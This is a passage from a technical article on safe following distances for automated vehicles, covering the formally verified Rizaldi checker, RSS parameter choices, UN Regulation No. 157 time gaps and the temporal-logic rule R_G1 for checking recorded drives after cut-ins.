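The checker first compares the gap with the ego vehicle's stopping distance and passes the gap if it is larger. Otherwise, it tests whether the ego vehicle is faster but would stop sooner. If so, it compares the gap with the catch-up distance, and if not, with the difference in stopping distances. The first comparison never changes the verdict, since a gap that passes it would also pass the later test, but it needs no information about the lead vehicle's speed or brakes.

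When the ego vehicle has the stronger brakes, the catch-up distance is never smaller than the difference in stopping distances. Rizaldi and colleagues proved this by reducing it to the fact that the square of the difference between the two stopping times cannot be negative. The same algebra shows that, for given brakes, the error from simply subtracting the stopping distances grows with the square of the difference between the stopping times, so it is largest when a vehicle with good brakes follows one with poor brakes.

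Engineers had been using the subtraction for decades. According to Rizaldi and colleagues, it appears in Gipps's widely used traffic simulation model and in two collision-warning algorithms. It is correct there because these works assume that all vehicles brake equally hard, in which case the faster vehicle can never stop sooner. Without that assumption, the formula is wrong. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast found this problem in the following-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. They modelled braking and found collisions midway through it that the formula did not detect, so they added a second expression to cover them.

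A checker has to test whether the conditions for each expression hold before using it. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the larger of the catch-up distance and the difference in stopping distances to estimate whether braking alone could still prevent a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s behind a lead vehicle at 30 m/s, with braking strengths of 10 and 5 m/s² as before. The catch-up formula gives 40 metres, even though the lead vehicle is pulling away the whole time and no gap is too small. A checker that always took the larger value would reject many harmless gaps.

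### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that the checker is sound and complete, meaning that it passes a situation if and only if the two vehicles never collide when both brake fully.

In this example, a checker that used only the ego vehicle's stopping distance would be sound but not complete, because it would reject a gap of 20 metres although any gap over 10 metres is safe. A checker that used only the difference in stopping distances would be complete but not sound, because it would accept every safe gap but also the unsafe 7-metre gap. A checker with both properties uses the exact minimum distance, since a smaller minimum would allow a collision and a larger one would reject a safe gap.

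A failed check means that the vehicles would have collided if both had braked fully at that moment. They may not actually have collided, or even come close.

The theorem applies to exact numbers. Measurements contain errors, so Rizaldi and colleagues also wrote a version of the check that accepts a range for each input, such as a speed between 29.9 and 30.1 m/s, and passes a gap only if it can show that the gap is safe for every value in the ranges. This version is still sound but no longer complete, because it may reject a safe gap when the ranges are too wide or the arithmetic is too coarse.

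These results hold within the model. Rizaldi (2019) remarks in his doctoral thesis, *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, that nobody can guarantee with complete certainty that a distance is always safe, because certain assumptions have to hold. There are four main ones.

The model assumes constant braking strength, but real braking varies during a single stop. Koopman and colleagues note that a slope, a change of road surface or overheated brakes can weaken it, and that a vehicle in a tight bend needs part of its tyres' grip for turning. *Vision Zero* (2019) drops the assumption but keeps the descriptive definition. It uses a "braking profile", which describes how a vehicle's speed falls over time from its initial state. A gap is safe for two given profiles if both vehicles come to a full stop without colliding. With this more general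 approach, there may no longer be a short formula to compare the gap with, and one has to calculate the minimum for each pair of profiles.

The formula also requires the braking strengths of both vehicles. An automated vehicle can measure the speed of the car ahead but not the condition of its brakes and tyres, so whoever uses the formula has to choose a braking strength for the lead vehicle. The guarantee holds only if the lead vehicle brakes no harder than that.

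The derivation assumes that the vehicles stay in one lane and only brake. Ruan and colleagues note that a driver may be able to steer out of a collision that braking cannot prevent. The rule therefore rejects some gaps from which a driver could have escaped. It also leaves out all other road users, including the driver behind, who has to react to the ego vehicle's full braking.

Finally, the ego vehicle reacts instantly. This last assumption has the strangest consequence.

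### Adding a reaction time

If both vehicles have the same speed and the same brakes, their stopping distances are equal and the difference is zero. The checker then passes any gap, even one centimetre at 130 km/h, which is clearly insufficient. The mathematics is still correct, because two such vehicles stay the same distance apart if they begin to brake at the same instant.

In 2016, Rizaldi and colleagues justified the assumption of zero reaction time by saying that an autonomous vehicle can react almost instantly. Even a short delay matters at motorway speeds, since a vehicle travelling at 36 m/s covers 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second. The following year, in their paper with legal scholars on overtaking rules, Rizaldi and colleagues added a reaction time because autonomous vehicles share the road with human drivers.

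Let the reaction time be δ seconds, during which the ego vehicle continues at its initial speed. It covers an extra v<sub>e</sub>δ metres before it starts to brake, so the difference in stopping distances becomes

v<sub>e</sub>δ + v<sub>e</sub>²/(2b<sub>e</sub>) − v<sub>l</sub>²/(2b<sub>l</sub>).

If both vehicles have the same speed and brakes, only v<sub>e</sub>δ remains. At 30 m/s with a reaction time of one second, the gap has to exceed 30 metres. The required time gap then equals the reaction time, so the French two-second rule can be read as the minimum for two identical vehicles at the same speed when the driver behind takes two seconds to react.

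This result doesn't depend on braking strength, so ice makes no difference if both vehicles brake equally badly on it. But a small difference between their braking adds more to the required distance on ice than on a dry road. At 25 m/s on a dry road, an ego vehicle that brakes at 7.2 m/s² behind one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 4 metres in addition to its reaction distance. If ice cuts both decelerations to a quarter, it needs about 17 metres.

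The catch-up distance changes as well. The lead vehicle is already braking while the ego vehicle is not, so the gap shrinks by (v<sub>e</sub> − v<sub>l</sub>)δ + ½b<sub>l</sub>δ² during the reaction time, and the difference in speed has grown to v<sub>e</sub> − v<sub>l</sub> + b<sub>l</sub>δ by the end of it. Applying the earlier formula from that moment on gives a minimum of

(v<sub>e</sub> − v<sub>l</sub>)δ + ½b<sub>l</sub>δ² + (v<sub>e</sub> − v<sub>l</sub> + b<sub>l</sub>δ)²/(2(b<sub>e</sub> − b<sub>l</sub>)).

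This minimum applies if the ego vehicle is the faster one when it begins to brake and would still stop sooner, counting its reaction time. For the vehicles in the 7-metre example, the results are:

| Reaction time (s) | Difference in stopping distances (m) | Correct minimum (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 21.25 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 50 |

The two columns agree for reaction times of one second or more, because the ego vehicle then no longer stops earlier than the lead vehicle. The simple subtraction is therefore correct here when the reaction is slow, and its error matters most for vehicles that react quickly, as automated ones should.

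A reaction time can also cause this problem where it would not otherwise occur. Koopman and colleagues describe an ego vehicle with good brakes that has matched its speed to a lead vehicle with much worse ones. Suppose both travel at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle brakes at 10 m/s² after a reaction time of one second, and the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². The ego vehicle's stopping distance is 15 metres shorter than the lead vehicle's, so a checker based on the difference would accept any gap. But the lead vehicle has slowed to 25 m/s by the time the ego vehicle brakes, and the vehicles collide unless the initial gap was more than 5 metres.

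### What a theorem prover adds

The algebra above is short enough to do by hand, and the formulas could be found without Isabelle. Rizaldi and colleagues acknowledge that Wilson had already identified safe regions in 2001 that match both the catch-up distance and the difference in stopping distances, partly by reading them off graphs. A theorem prover adds assurance that no case is missing.

People who write proofs on paper tend to skip cases that look obvious, such as the claim that a vehicle is safe if it stops behind the one ahead. Isabelle would have rejected a proof that relied on this claim without proving it. When Rizaldi and colleagues added the reaction time, the three stopping positions became five cases, because the lead vehicle's position when the ego vehicle begins to brake also matters. While formalising the problem, they found they needed two more distinctions, depending on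 whether the lead vehicle stops before or after the reaction time ends.

Their printed paper also contains a sign error of the kind that a prover rules out. In the formula for the ego vehicle's motion, the vehicle comes to rest at its stopping time *minus* the reaction time, where it should be *plus*. The published Isabelle code has the correct sign, so a checker generated from it would not contain the mistake, which a reader could copy by programming the formula from the paper.

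This assurance takes work, as the proof runs to about 130 lines just for the step that establishes when a vehicle collides even though it would stop behind the other. But the proof does not have to be repeated for each vehicle, and the finished checker needs only a few multiplications and comparisons. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the proof under the same title as the original paper in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of proofs for Isabelle, so other people can check it.

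Proofs about vehicles often assume a safe distance without justifying it. Rizaldi's thesis mentions work by Larsen and colleagues, who formally verified a controller on the assumption that 5 metres was a safe distance. Even if their proof is correct, it does not show that a vehicle 5 metres behind another is safe.

### Agreeing on the definition

Rizaldi and colleagues say that, because Isabelle checks the reasoning, one only has to trust how they specified the safe distance. One also has to trust Isabelle itself and the tool that turns its definitions into a program. This is still useful because a few lines of definitions are much easier to review than a long proof, but Isabelle cannot check whether those definitions capture what "safe" should mean. If Rizaldi and colleagues had defined a collision as the ego vehicle stopping level with or beyond the lead vehicle's stopping point, Isabelle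 would have accepted a proof that the difference in stopping distances is sound and complete, and the 7-metre gap would have counted as safe.

Legal language does not always exclude that definition. In Rizaldi and colleagues' German legal analysis, the decisive factor is that the following vehicle must be able to stop behind the one in front after an unexpected emergency brake. A programmer, though not a judge, might read this literally as a statement about where the vehicles end up, and the 7-metre example would then satisfy it.

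A more serious question is what "suddenly slow down or stop" covers. In the comments to the Isabelle code, Rizaldi and Immler (2026) paraphrase the Convention as ruling out a collision "whenever the vehicle in front and the ego vehicle apply maximum deceleration". But a vehicle can also stop because it hits something. If the lead vehicle runs into a broken-down lorry, it stops almost on the spot, far short of the stopping distance the formula assumes. The ego vehicle would then need a gap larger than its own stopping distance, which is 45 metres in the example, while the formula requires just over 10.

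The choice between these readings matters in practice, because requiring full stopping distances would make motorways much emptier. Some French driving experts thought 170 metres necessary at 130 km/h. They may have had the stricter reading in mind, since a car that takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 166 metres to stop. French law and German court practice use much shorter distances, which suggests that neither country reads the duty so strictly. Emergency braking is therefore the more plausible reading, but it is an interpretation of the treaty, and lawyers could dispute it without finding any fault in the proof.

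The definition also leaves no margin. In the 7-metre example, a gap of 10.01 metres would pass, although the vehicles would come within one centimetre of each other while both were still travelling at 10 m/s. This satisfies the wording of the Convention, which mentions only avoiding a collision, but a court could reasonably find the gap insufficient. Some of the engineering formulas reviewed in Rizaldi's thesis add a fixed extra distance for this reason. Adding one to the rule is easy and would keep the checker sound, but the checker would no longer be complete for the original definition, because it would reject some gaps that avoid a collision.

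Rizaldi and colleagues also argue that autonomous vehicles that always comply with traffic rules should not be held liable for any accident. The theorem does not support this, because it shows only that a certain gap prevents one kind of rear-end collision under stated assumptions, and who should pay when one of those assumptions fails is a legal question.

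## Choosing the reaction time and braking values

The formula for the minimum following distance comes from physics, but people must choose the reaction time and braking values that go into it. Any choice covers some emergencies and leaves out more extreme ones. Choosing the values therefore means deciding how much risk of a rear-end collision to accept and how much more space to leave between cars to reduce it.

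### The RSS formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of driving rules, has a separate parameter for each of these choices. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. They argue that nobody could drive if they had to allow for the worst possible behaviour from everyone else. Drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about what others might do, and RSS gives those assumptions numerical values.

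For following distance there are four assumptions:

- The ego vehicle takes δ seconds to respond.
- During that time, it accelerates by at most a.
- After that, it brakes by at least b<sub>e</sub>.
- The lead vehicle brakes by at most b<sub>l</sub>.

The minimum following distance is then

v<sub>e</sub>δ + ½aδ² + (v<sub>e</sub> + aδ)²/(2b<sub>e</sub>) − v<sub>l</sub>²/(2b<sub>l</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and take as illustrative values a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the lead vehicle. The terms are:

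- 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres, which the ego vehicle covers during the reaction time at its initial speed
- ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres more, because it may be accelerating
- 31² ÷ (2 × 4) = 120.1 metres to stop, from the 31 m/s it has reached by then
- 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56.3 metres, which the lead vehicle covers while stopping and which the formula subtracts.

The minimum is 79.1 metres. Without the acceleration it would be 71.3 metres. Most of that difference comes from the longer braking distance at the higher speed.

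In RSS, the ego vehicle's braking value b<sub>e</sub> is the minimum braking it must apply, whereas in the formula of Rizaldi and colleagues it stood for full braking. When the gap falls below the minimum, the vehicle may take δ seconds to respond and must then brake by at least b<sub>e</sub> until the gap is large enough again. A low value therefore makes the required gap longer and leaves braking power in reserve.

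Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in their proof that the ego vehicle's braking value, b<sub>e</sub>, is lower than the lead vehicle's, b<sub>l</sub>. Under that assumption, their formula is correct and needs no separate expression for a collision midway through braking. They also suggest a higher b<sub>e</sub> for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. If an engineer followed this suggestion and raised b<sub>e</sub> above b<sub>l</sub>, the formula would again fail to detect the collisions that Koopman and colleagues found.

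### Four distances for the same situation

The following table compares four rules for two vehicles that both travel at 30 m/s.

| Rule | Calculation | Minimum gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues: reaction 0.3 s, ego braking 10 m/s², lead braking 10.5 m/s² | 30 × 0.3 + 900/20 − 900/21 | 11 m | 0.4 s |
| Half the speedometer reading (Germany) | 108 ÷ 2 | 54 m | 1.8 s |
| Two seconds (France) | 30 × 2 | 60 m | 2.0 s |
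| RSS with the illustrative values | 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 | 79 m | 2.6 s |

The longest distance is seven times the shortest, and the ego vehicle's braking value is enough to explain the difference. Changing only this value in the set from Maierhofer and colleagues, from 10 to 4 m/s², raises the minimum from 11 to 79 metres. The other differences between their set and the RSS set almost cancel out, because RSS has a longer reaction time, which increases the distance, but here also weaker braking by the lead vehicle, which reduces it.

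The French and German figures contain no braking values, but one can work out how much difference in braking they allow for. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 30 m/s and reacts after one second has 30 metres left to make up for weaker brakes. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the driver has to brake at no less than about 5.2 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

Changing one RSS value at a time shows how much each matters. With all four illustrative values, the minimum is 79 metres.

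| Value changed | Illustrative value | Minimum if halved | Minimum if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 68 m | 103 m |
| Acceleration while reacting | 2 m/s² | 75 m | 87 m |
| Ego braking | 4 m/s² | 199 m | 19 m |
| Lead braking | 8 m/s² | 23 m | 107 m |

Some of these values are unrealistic, since no ordinary car brakes at 16 m/s², but smaller changes rank the parameters in the same order. Making each value 10 per cent less favourable adds 13 metres to the minimum distance for the ego vehicle's braking, 5 for the lead vehicle's braking, 2 for the reaction time and 1 for the acceleration. At this speed, halving the reaction time shortens the distance slightly less than having the ego vehicle brake at 4.5 instead of 4 m/s², although faster reactions are an obvious advantage of automated vehicles.

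### Working backwards from an accepted distance

An engineer can also start from a distance that people already accept and look for values that produce it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses RSS with a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 and 8 m/s². The braking value of 6 was chosen so that the distance in metres would roughly match a rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in km/h. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the formula gives 53 metres and the rule of thumb gives 54.

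This is a reasonable way to get a rule that suits German roads, but the agreement is then not evidence that 54 metres is safe. The chosen value of 6 m/s² is also hard to reconcile with its description as the maximum *comfortable* braking rate. UN rules for automated lane keeping treat a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision, so 6 m/s² is already emergency braking.

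Choosing a value for the lead vehicle's braking most clearly involves a judgement about risk. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a very high value makes a real car less likely to brake harder than assumed, but leads to extremely defensive driving. If the value is infinite, the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which requires a gap of 135 metres at 30 m/s with the other illustrative values. The researchers conclude that regulators should set the values, and that these may differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

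Exceeding an assumption does not always cause a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps the 79 metres and the lead vehicle brakes at 10.5 m/s² instead of 8. The guarantee no longer applies, but the ego vehicle still stops in time if it brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4. At the 11-metre minimum of Maierhofer and colleagues, the ego vehicle has no such reserve, because that distance already depends on braking close to the tyres' limit on a dry road.

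A regulator could, in principle, derive the values from a target accident rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes one fatality per million hours, and they think society will expect machines to cause no more than one per billion hours. To derive a braking value from such a target, the regulator would need to know how often lead vehicles brake harder than, say, 8 m/s², how often the car behind is at the minimum distance when they do, and how severe the resulting collisions are. Without such data, 8 m/s² is an informed guess that harder braking is rare enough to ignore.

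### The distance rule in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems, sets a minimum following distance. These systems steer and control the speed for long periods on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), allowed them only in passenger cars and only at speeds up to 60 km/h. The minimum following distance is the vehicle's speed in metres per second multiplied by a time gap from a table.

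The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which contains amendments in force since January 2023, keeps these figures for cars, applies them to vans as well and adds longer time gaps for buses and lorries:

| Speed (km/h) | Cars and vans: time gap (s) | Cars and vans: minimum gap (m) | Buses and lorries: time gap (s) | Buses and lorries: minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
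| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 40.0 |

Linear interpolation gives the values for speeds between the rows. Below 7.2 km/h, the gap must still be at least 2 metres, or 2.4 metres for the heavier vehicles, unless the vehicle is stationary.

From 10 km/h upwards, the time gap for cars is one second plus a hundredth of a second for every km/h. Multiplying the gap by the speed gives a distance with one part proportional to speed and another proportional to its square, as in the formula derived from braking. The table matches that formula for a reaction time of one second, an ego vehicle that brakes at about 5.1 m/s² and a lead vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s². Other pairs of braking values fit equally well, because the regulation fixes only the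 resulting distance. If the pattern continued to 30 m/s, the minimum distance would be 62 metres, close to the 60 metres given by the French two-second rule.

The internationally agreed number does not extend above 60 km/h, to the speeds where collisions become more severe. The amendments allow lane keeping systems to drive at up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h they refer to the minimum following distances "in the country of operation". Early in the work, the British expert who reported for the group drafting the extension described its following distances as "in line with traffic rules", according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). French rules give a number, 72 metres at 130 km/h, but for passenger cars in Germany, § 4 StVO requires only a "sufficient distance".

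Even below 60 km/h, the distance in the table may not be enough, because the United Nations text separately requires the system to follow national traffic rules. At 60 km/h, France's two-second rule would require 33 metres, while the table requires less than 27. Since the table gives only a minimum, the car can satisfy both by keeping the longer distance.

### After a cut-in

The regulation also covers a case that the French article leaves out, in which the gap becomes too small because another vehicle cuts in or the lead vehicle slows down. The system must then restore the gap "at the next available opportunity" and without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. The automated car therefore does not violate the rule immediately, but the wording is less exact than the three seconds that Maierhofer and colleagues allow. A checker would need definitions of "opportunity"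 and "harsh" to determine whether the car had complied.

The system must keep the distances in the prescriptive table. A descriptive rule also requires it to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes at full power, unless that vehicle had cut in and left less than the minimum gap. At 60 km/h, the table leaves a comfortable margin. A car that reacts in half a second and follows at 26.7 metres can avoid a lead vehicle braking at 10 m/s² by braking at only 4.3 m/s².

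A separate formula determines when the system has to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in and then holds a lower, constant speed. It applies if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the car had clearly entered the lane, and if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, is more than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Multiplying this time by the closing speed gives the distance by which the gap shrinks during 0.35 seconds at that speed and then braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds are equal. A system travelling at 60 km/h must therefore avoid hitting a car that cuts in at 40 km/h if the gap is more than about 4.5 metres. For ordinary following at 60 km/h, the table requires 26.7 metres, partly because the lead vehicle might brake at any moment.

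The regulation sets further braking values for other purposes. When the system changes lanes in ordinary traffic, it may not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.0 m/s². In a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the system performs when the driver fails to take over or the vehicle has a severe fault, the limit is 3.7 m/s². The values differ because each depends on a different judgement about fairness and risk. The 6 m/s² value is higher than the lane-change limit because it applies to the braking that may be required of the automated vehicle itself to prevent a crash.

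### Standards that leave the number open

IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, covers the assumptions behind models such as RSS. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a developer must consider, including how hard a lead vehicle may brake. It does not prescribe the values, so two manufacturers can follow the standard and keep very different distances. The standard still makes the choice of values easier to examine, because developers who follow it must consider each assumption instead of leaving some implicit.

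The newest UN regulation goes further in this direction and covers automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first global regulation of fully autonomous driving. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it in June 2026. A United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months to object, and The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027.

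According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single "bright-line performance metric". AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, welcomed the draft as performance-based rather than prescriptive. None of these accounts mentions a fixed following distance. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs explains the requirements without adding obligations, so it could not introduce a binding number.

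A manufacturer would then choose its own values and defend them to the approving authority. This has an advantage over a table because the values can depend on the weather, the load and the condition of the brakes, but other drivers, courts and competitors may never learn them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to settle the values early so that the whole industry could build on them. A safety case does not do that unless the authorities publish the values they have accepted.

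### Brakes, slopes and wet roads

The variations in braking that Koopman and colleagues point out matter more when the assumed braking value is high. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces a car's braking by about 0.5 m/s². A car whose following distance assumes braking of 4 m/s² can compensate by applying the brakes harder, but one whose distance assumes 10 m/s² probably cannot.

This objection therefore applies most strongly to the short distance of Maierhofer and colleagues. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps 11 metres at 30 m/s, the lead vehicle brakes at 10.5 m/s² as assumed, and worn tyres limit the ego vehicle's braking to 7 m/s² instead of 10 m/s². The two collide after about two seconds, with the ego vehicle travelling 9 m/s (33 km/h) faster than the lead vehicle. The ego vehicle would have needed a gap of 30 metres to avoid the collision.

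Setting different values for wet and icy roads, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, answers only part of the objection. The ego vehicle can estimate the grip under its own tyres, but the car ahead may already have reached a dry or gritted stretch. A cautious engineer would have to assume poor grip for the ego vehicle and good grip for the car ahead, which on ice requires gaps no one could keep in traffic. Slowing down is more practical, because braking distances shrink with the square of the speed. UN Regulation No. 157 takes this approach. It sets the same time gaps for all weather but requires the system to adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather.

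The French complaint that 130 km/h calls for about 170 metres instead of 73 is about how the lead vehicle stops. With the illustrative RSS values, the minimum distance at that speed is 109 metres if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and 190 metres if it stops instantly. The two-second gap protects an alert driver if the car ahead brakes hard, but not if it hits an obstacle. The critics are right that such crashes happen, but a legislator can still decide that they are too rare to justify more than doubling every gap on the motorway. That decision requires accident statistics because it can't be derived from a formula.

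### Cut-ins and road capacity

A long gap also has drawbacks, one of which is that other drivers move into it. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is at fault, but the automated car behind still has to respond. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car moves in 50 metres ahead at the same speed. Most drivers would hardly notice, since the gap in metres is close to half their speed in km/h. But if the minimum distance is 79 metres, the situation counts as dangerous, and after its reaction time the automated car has to brake at 4 m/s² for almost a second before the rule is satisfied. This braking may alarm the driver behind the automated car more than the cut-in did.

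The UN's ban on harsh braking after a cut-in avoids this problem by allowing a gap that is temporarily too small. In its amended text, the UN also asks for strategies against "string instability", in which each vehicle brakes harder than the one in front, so a small disturbance grows as it travels back through the traffic. A following vehicle with a longer gap has more room to slow gently and damp the disturbance, so longer gaps can make traffic smoother even though fewer cars fit in the lane.

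Longer gaps reduce a lane's capacity. If cars are 5 metres long and all travel at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,660 cars an hour with two-second gaps and about 1,280 at the RSS distance of 79 metres. CEDR reported 2,300 vehicles an hour for Dutch motorway lanes, which would require gaps of about 42 metres at this speed. The effect is smaller while few cars are automated. If one car in ten kept 79 metres and the others 42, the lane would carry about 7 per cent less than if all kept 42, assuming nobody filled the longer gaps.

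*Vision Zero* aims to prevent such collisions without reducing the flow of traffic. To achieve this under the RSS formula by cutting the minimum distance to 42 metres, with the other illustrative values unchanged, the braking rate required of the ego vehicle would have to rise from 4 to 5.8 m/s². Ordinary brakes can do this on a dry road, and the car would seldom need to brake so hard. When it did, its passengers would have to accept emergency braking. In rain or snow, the car would need a longer gap or a lower speed.

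## Checking a recorded drive against the rule

With chosen reaction and braking values, the formula for the minimum following distance gives the distance required at a single moment. Checking a whole drive also requires specifying which vehicles to measure the gap to, when the rule applies, and how long a driver may take to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in. Maierhofer and colleagues specified these in a temporal-logic formula called R_G1.

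### Four steps from the law to the formula

Maierhofer and colleagues work in four steps:

1. They extract the relevant duties from traffic law, court decisions and advice from lawyers. R_G1 draws on § 4(1) of the StVO and Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention.
2. They restate each duty in precise ordinary language, including the situation in which it applies. One legal paragraph can yield several rules. § 4(1), for example, also restricts when a driver may brake, and this became a rule of its own.
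3. They define the predicates and functions that the restated sentence needs, in a form that other rules can reuse.
4. They combine these into a temporal-logic formula that matches the sentence.

For R_G1, the sentence from the second step requires the ego vehicle to keep enough distance from the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or more of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too little room, the ego vehicle must restore the distance within a fixed time after the start of the cut-in. A lawyer can review this sentence without knowing formal logic. The review matters because the sentence adds a provision for cut-ins and a time limit for recovering from them, neither of which appears in § 4(1) of the statute.

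### Reading R_G1 piece by piece

With shortened names and the time limit of three seconds filled in, the formula is

□ (same-lane ∧ in-front ∧ ¬ once<sub>[0,3]</sub> (cut-in ∧ previously ¬ cut-in) → safe-distance).

Its parts have the following meanings:

- **□**: always.
- **same-lane**: the two vehicles occupy at least one common lane. A vehicle that straddles a line occupies both lanes.
- **in-front**: the whole of the other vehicle is ahead of the ego vehicle.
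- **cut-in**: the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, including one of the ego vehicle's, and is heading sideways towards the ego vehicle's path.
- **cut-in ∧ previously ¬ cut-in**: a cut-in is under way now but was not at the previous reading. This picks out the moment at which it starts.
- **¬ once<sub>[0,3]</sub>**: no such start occurred during the past three seconds.
- **safe-distance**: the gap is larger than the minimum following distance.

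The checker applies the formula to every vehicle within sensor range, so the second car ahead counts as well as the first.

The formula starts the three-second exemption when the side of the other car crosses the line, which is not obvious from the rule in ordinary language. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that vehicles in aerial recordings of Chinese motorways took about 2.8 seconds on average to cross the line. An average cut-in therefore uses up nearly the whole exemption. If the crossing takes more than three seconds, the exemption ends while the other car is still straddling the line.

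Only the other vehicle's lane change triggers the exemption. A driver who pulls in too closely behind someone else breaks R_G1 immediately, which seems right, since she created the small gap herself. Less desirably, if the other car straightens up on the line for a moment and then turns in again, the formula counts a second start and the three-second exemption begins again. A small error in the measured heading could have the same effect.

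### Checking a cut-in

Suppose the ego vehicle and another car both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the other car begins to cut in 8 metres ahead. With the values Maierhofer and colleagues chose, the minimum following distance is about 11.1 metres. The other car holds its speed, while the ego vehicle slows by 0.24 m/s every second in one drive and by 0.20 m/s every second in another. At this speed, most cars would slow faster than in either drive if the driver just lifted her foot off the accelerator.

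The table shows the gap minus the required gap, so a negative number means that the gap is too small.

| Time since the cut-in began (s) | First drive (m) | Second drive (m) | Does R_G1 require the distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.14 | −3.14 | no |
| 1 | −2.23 | −2.38 | no |
| 2 | −1.09 | −1.43 | no |
| 3 | +0.29 | −0.28 | no, for the last time |
| 3.1 | +0.44 | −0.16 | yes |
| 4 | +1.90 | +1.07 | yes |

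The gap becomes large enough after 2.8 seconds in the first drive, which passes, and after 3.2 seconds in the second, which fails. With ten readings per second, the gap in the second drive is 16 centimetres too short at one reading and 3 centimetres too short at the next. These two readings make the entire drive a violation because the formula begins with "always".

The ego vehicle recovers mainly because the required gap shrinks as the vehicle slows and needs less room to stop. During the first three seconds of the first drive, the required gap shrinks by about 2.4 metres, while the actual gap grows by only about 1.1 metres. The deadline is very easy to meet with these values, but the illustrative RSS values require a gap of 79 metres, so the same cut-in would leave the ego vehicle 71 metres short.

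### Measuring how well a drive complies

Signal temporal logic (STL) assigns a drive a margin, or robustness, calculated from numbers like those in the table. The margin is positive if the drive satisfies the rule and negative if it does not. For a rule that begins with "always", it is the smallest margin at any moment of the drive. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives the example of a rule that two cars must never be less than 2 metres apart. Under that rule, only the moment when the cars are closest affects the result.

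Counting only the readings at which R_G1 requires the distance, the first drive has a margin of +0.44 metres and the second of −0.16 metres. In the second drive, if the car ahead had braked at 3.1 seconds as hard as the rule assumes, the ego vehicle would have needed another 16 centimetres to stop and would have hit the stationary car at about 1.8 m/s, or 6 km/h.

Taking the smallest value ignores how long a violation lasts. A driver who comes too close once in an hour gets the same margin as one who stays that close for the whole hour. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* lists alternatives that use averages or sums, which account for duration but can let periods of safe driving offset violations.

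A margin in metres works well for distance, but R_G1 also contains predicates such as "same-lane". *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that an inaccurate margin for one predicate makes the margin of the whole formula inaccurate. It proposes predicting a set of possible movements for the vehicles and deriving the margin from the probability that the predicate will hold. A car drifting towards the lane line then gets a different margin from one driving parallel to the line at the same distance.

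### Millions of readings from an American motorway

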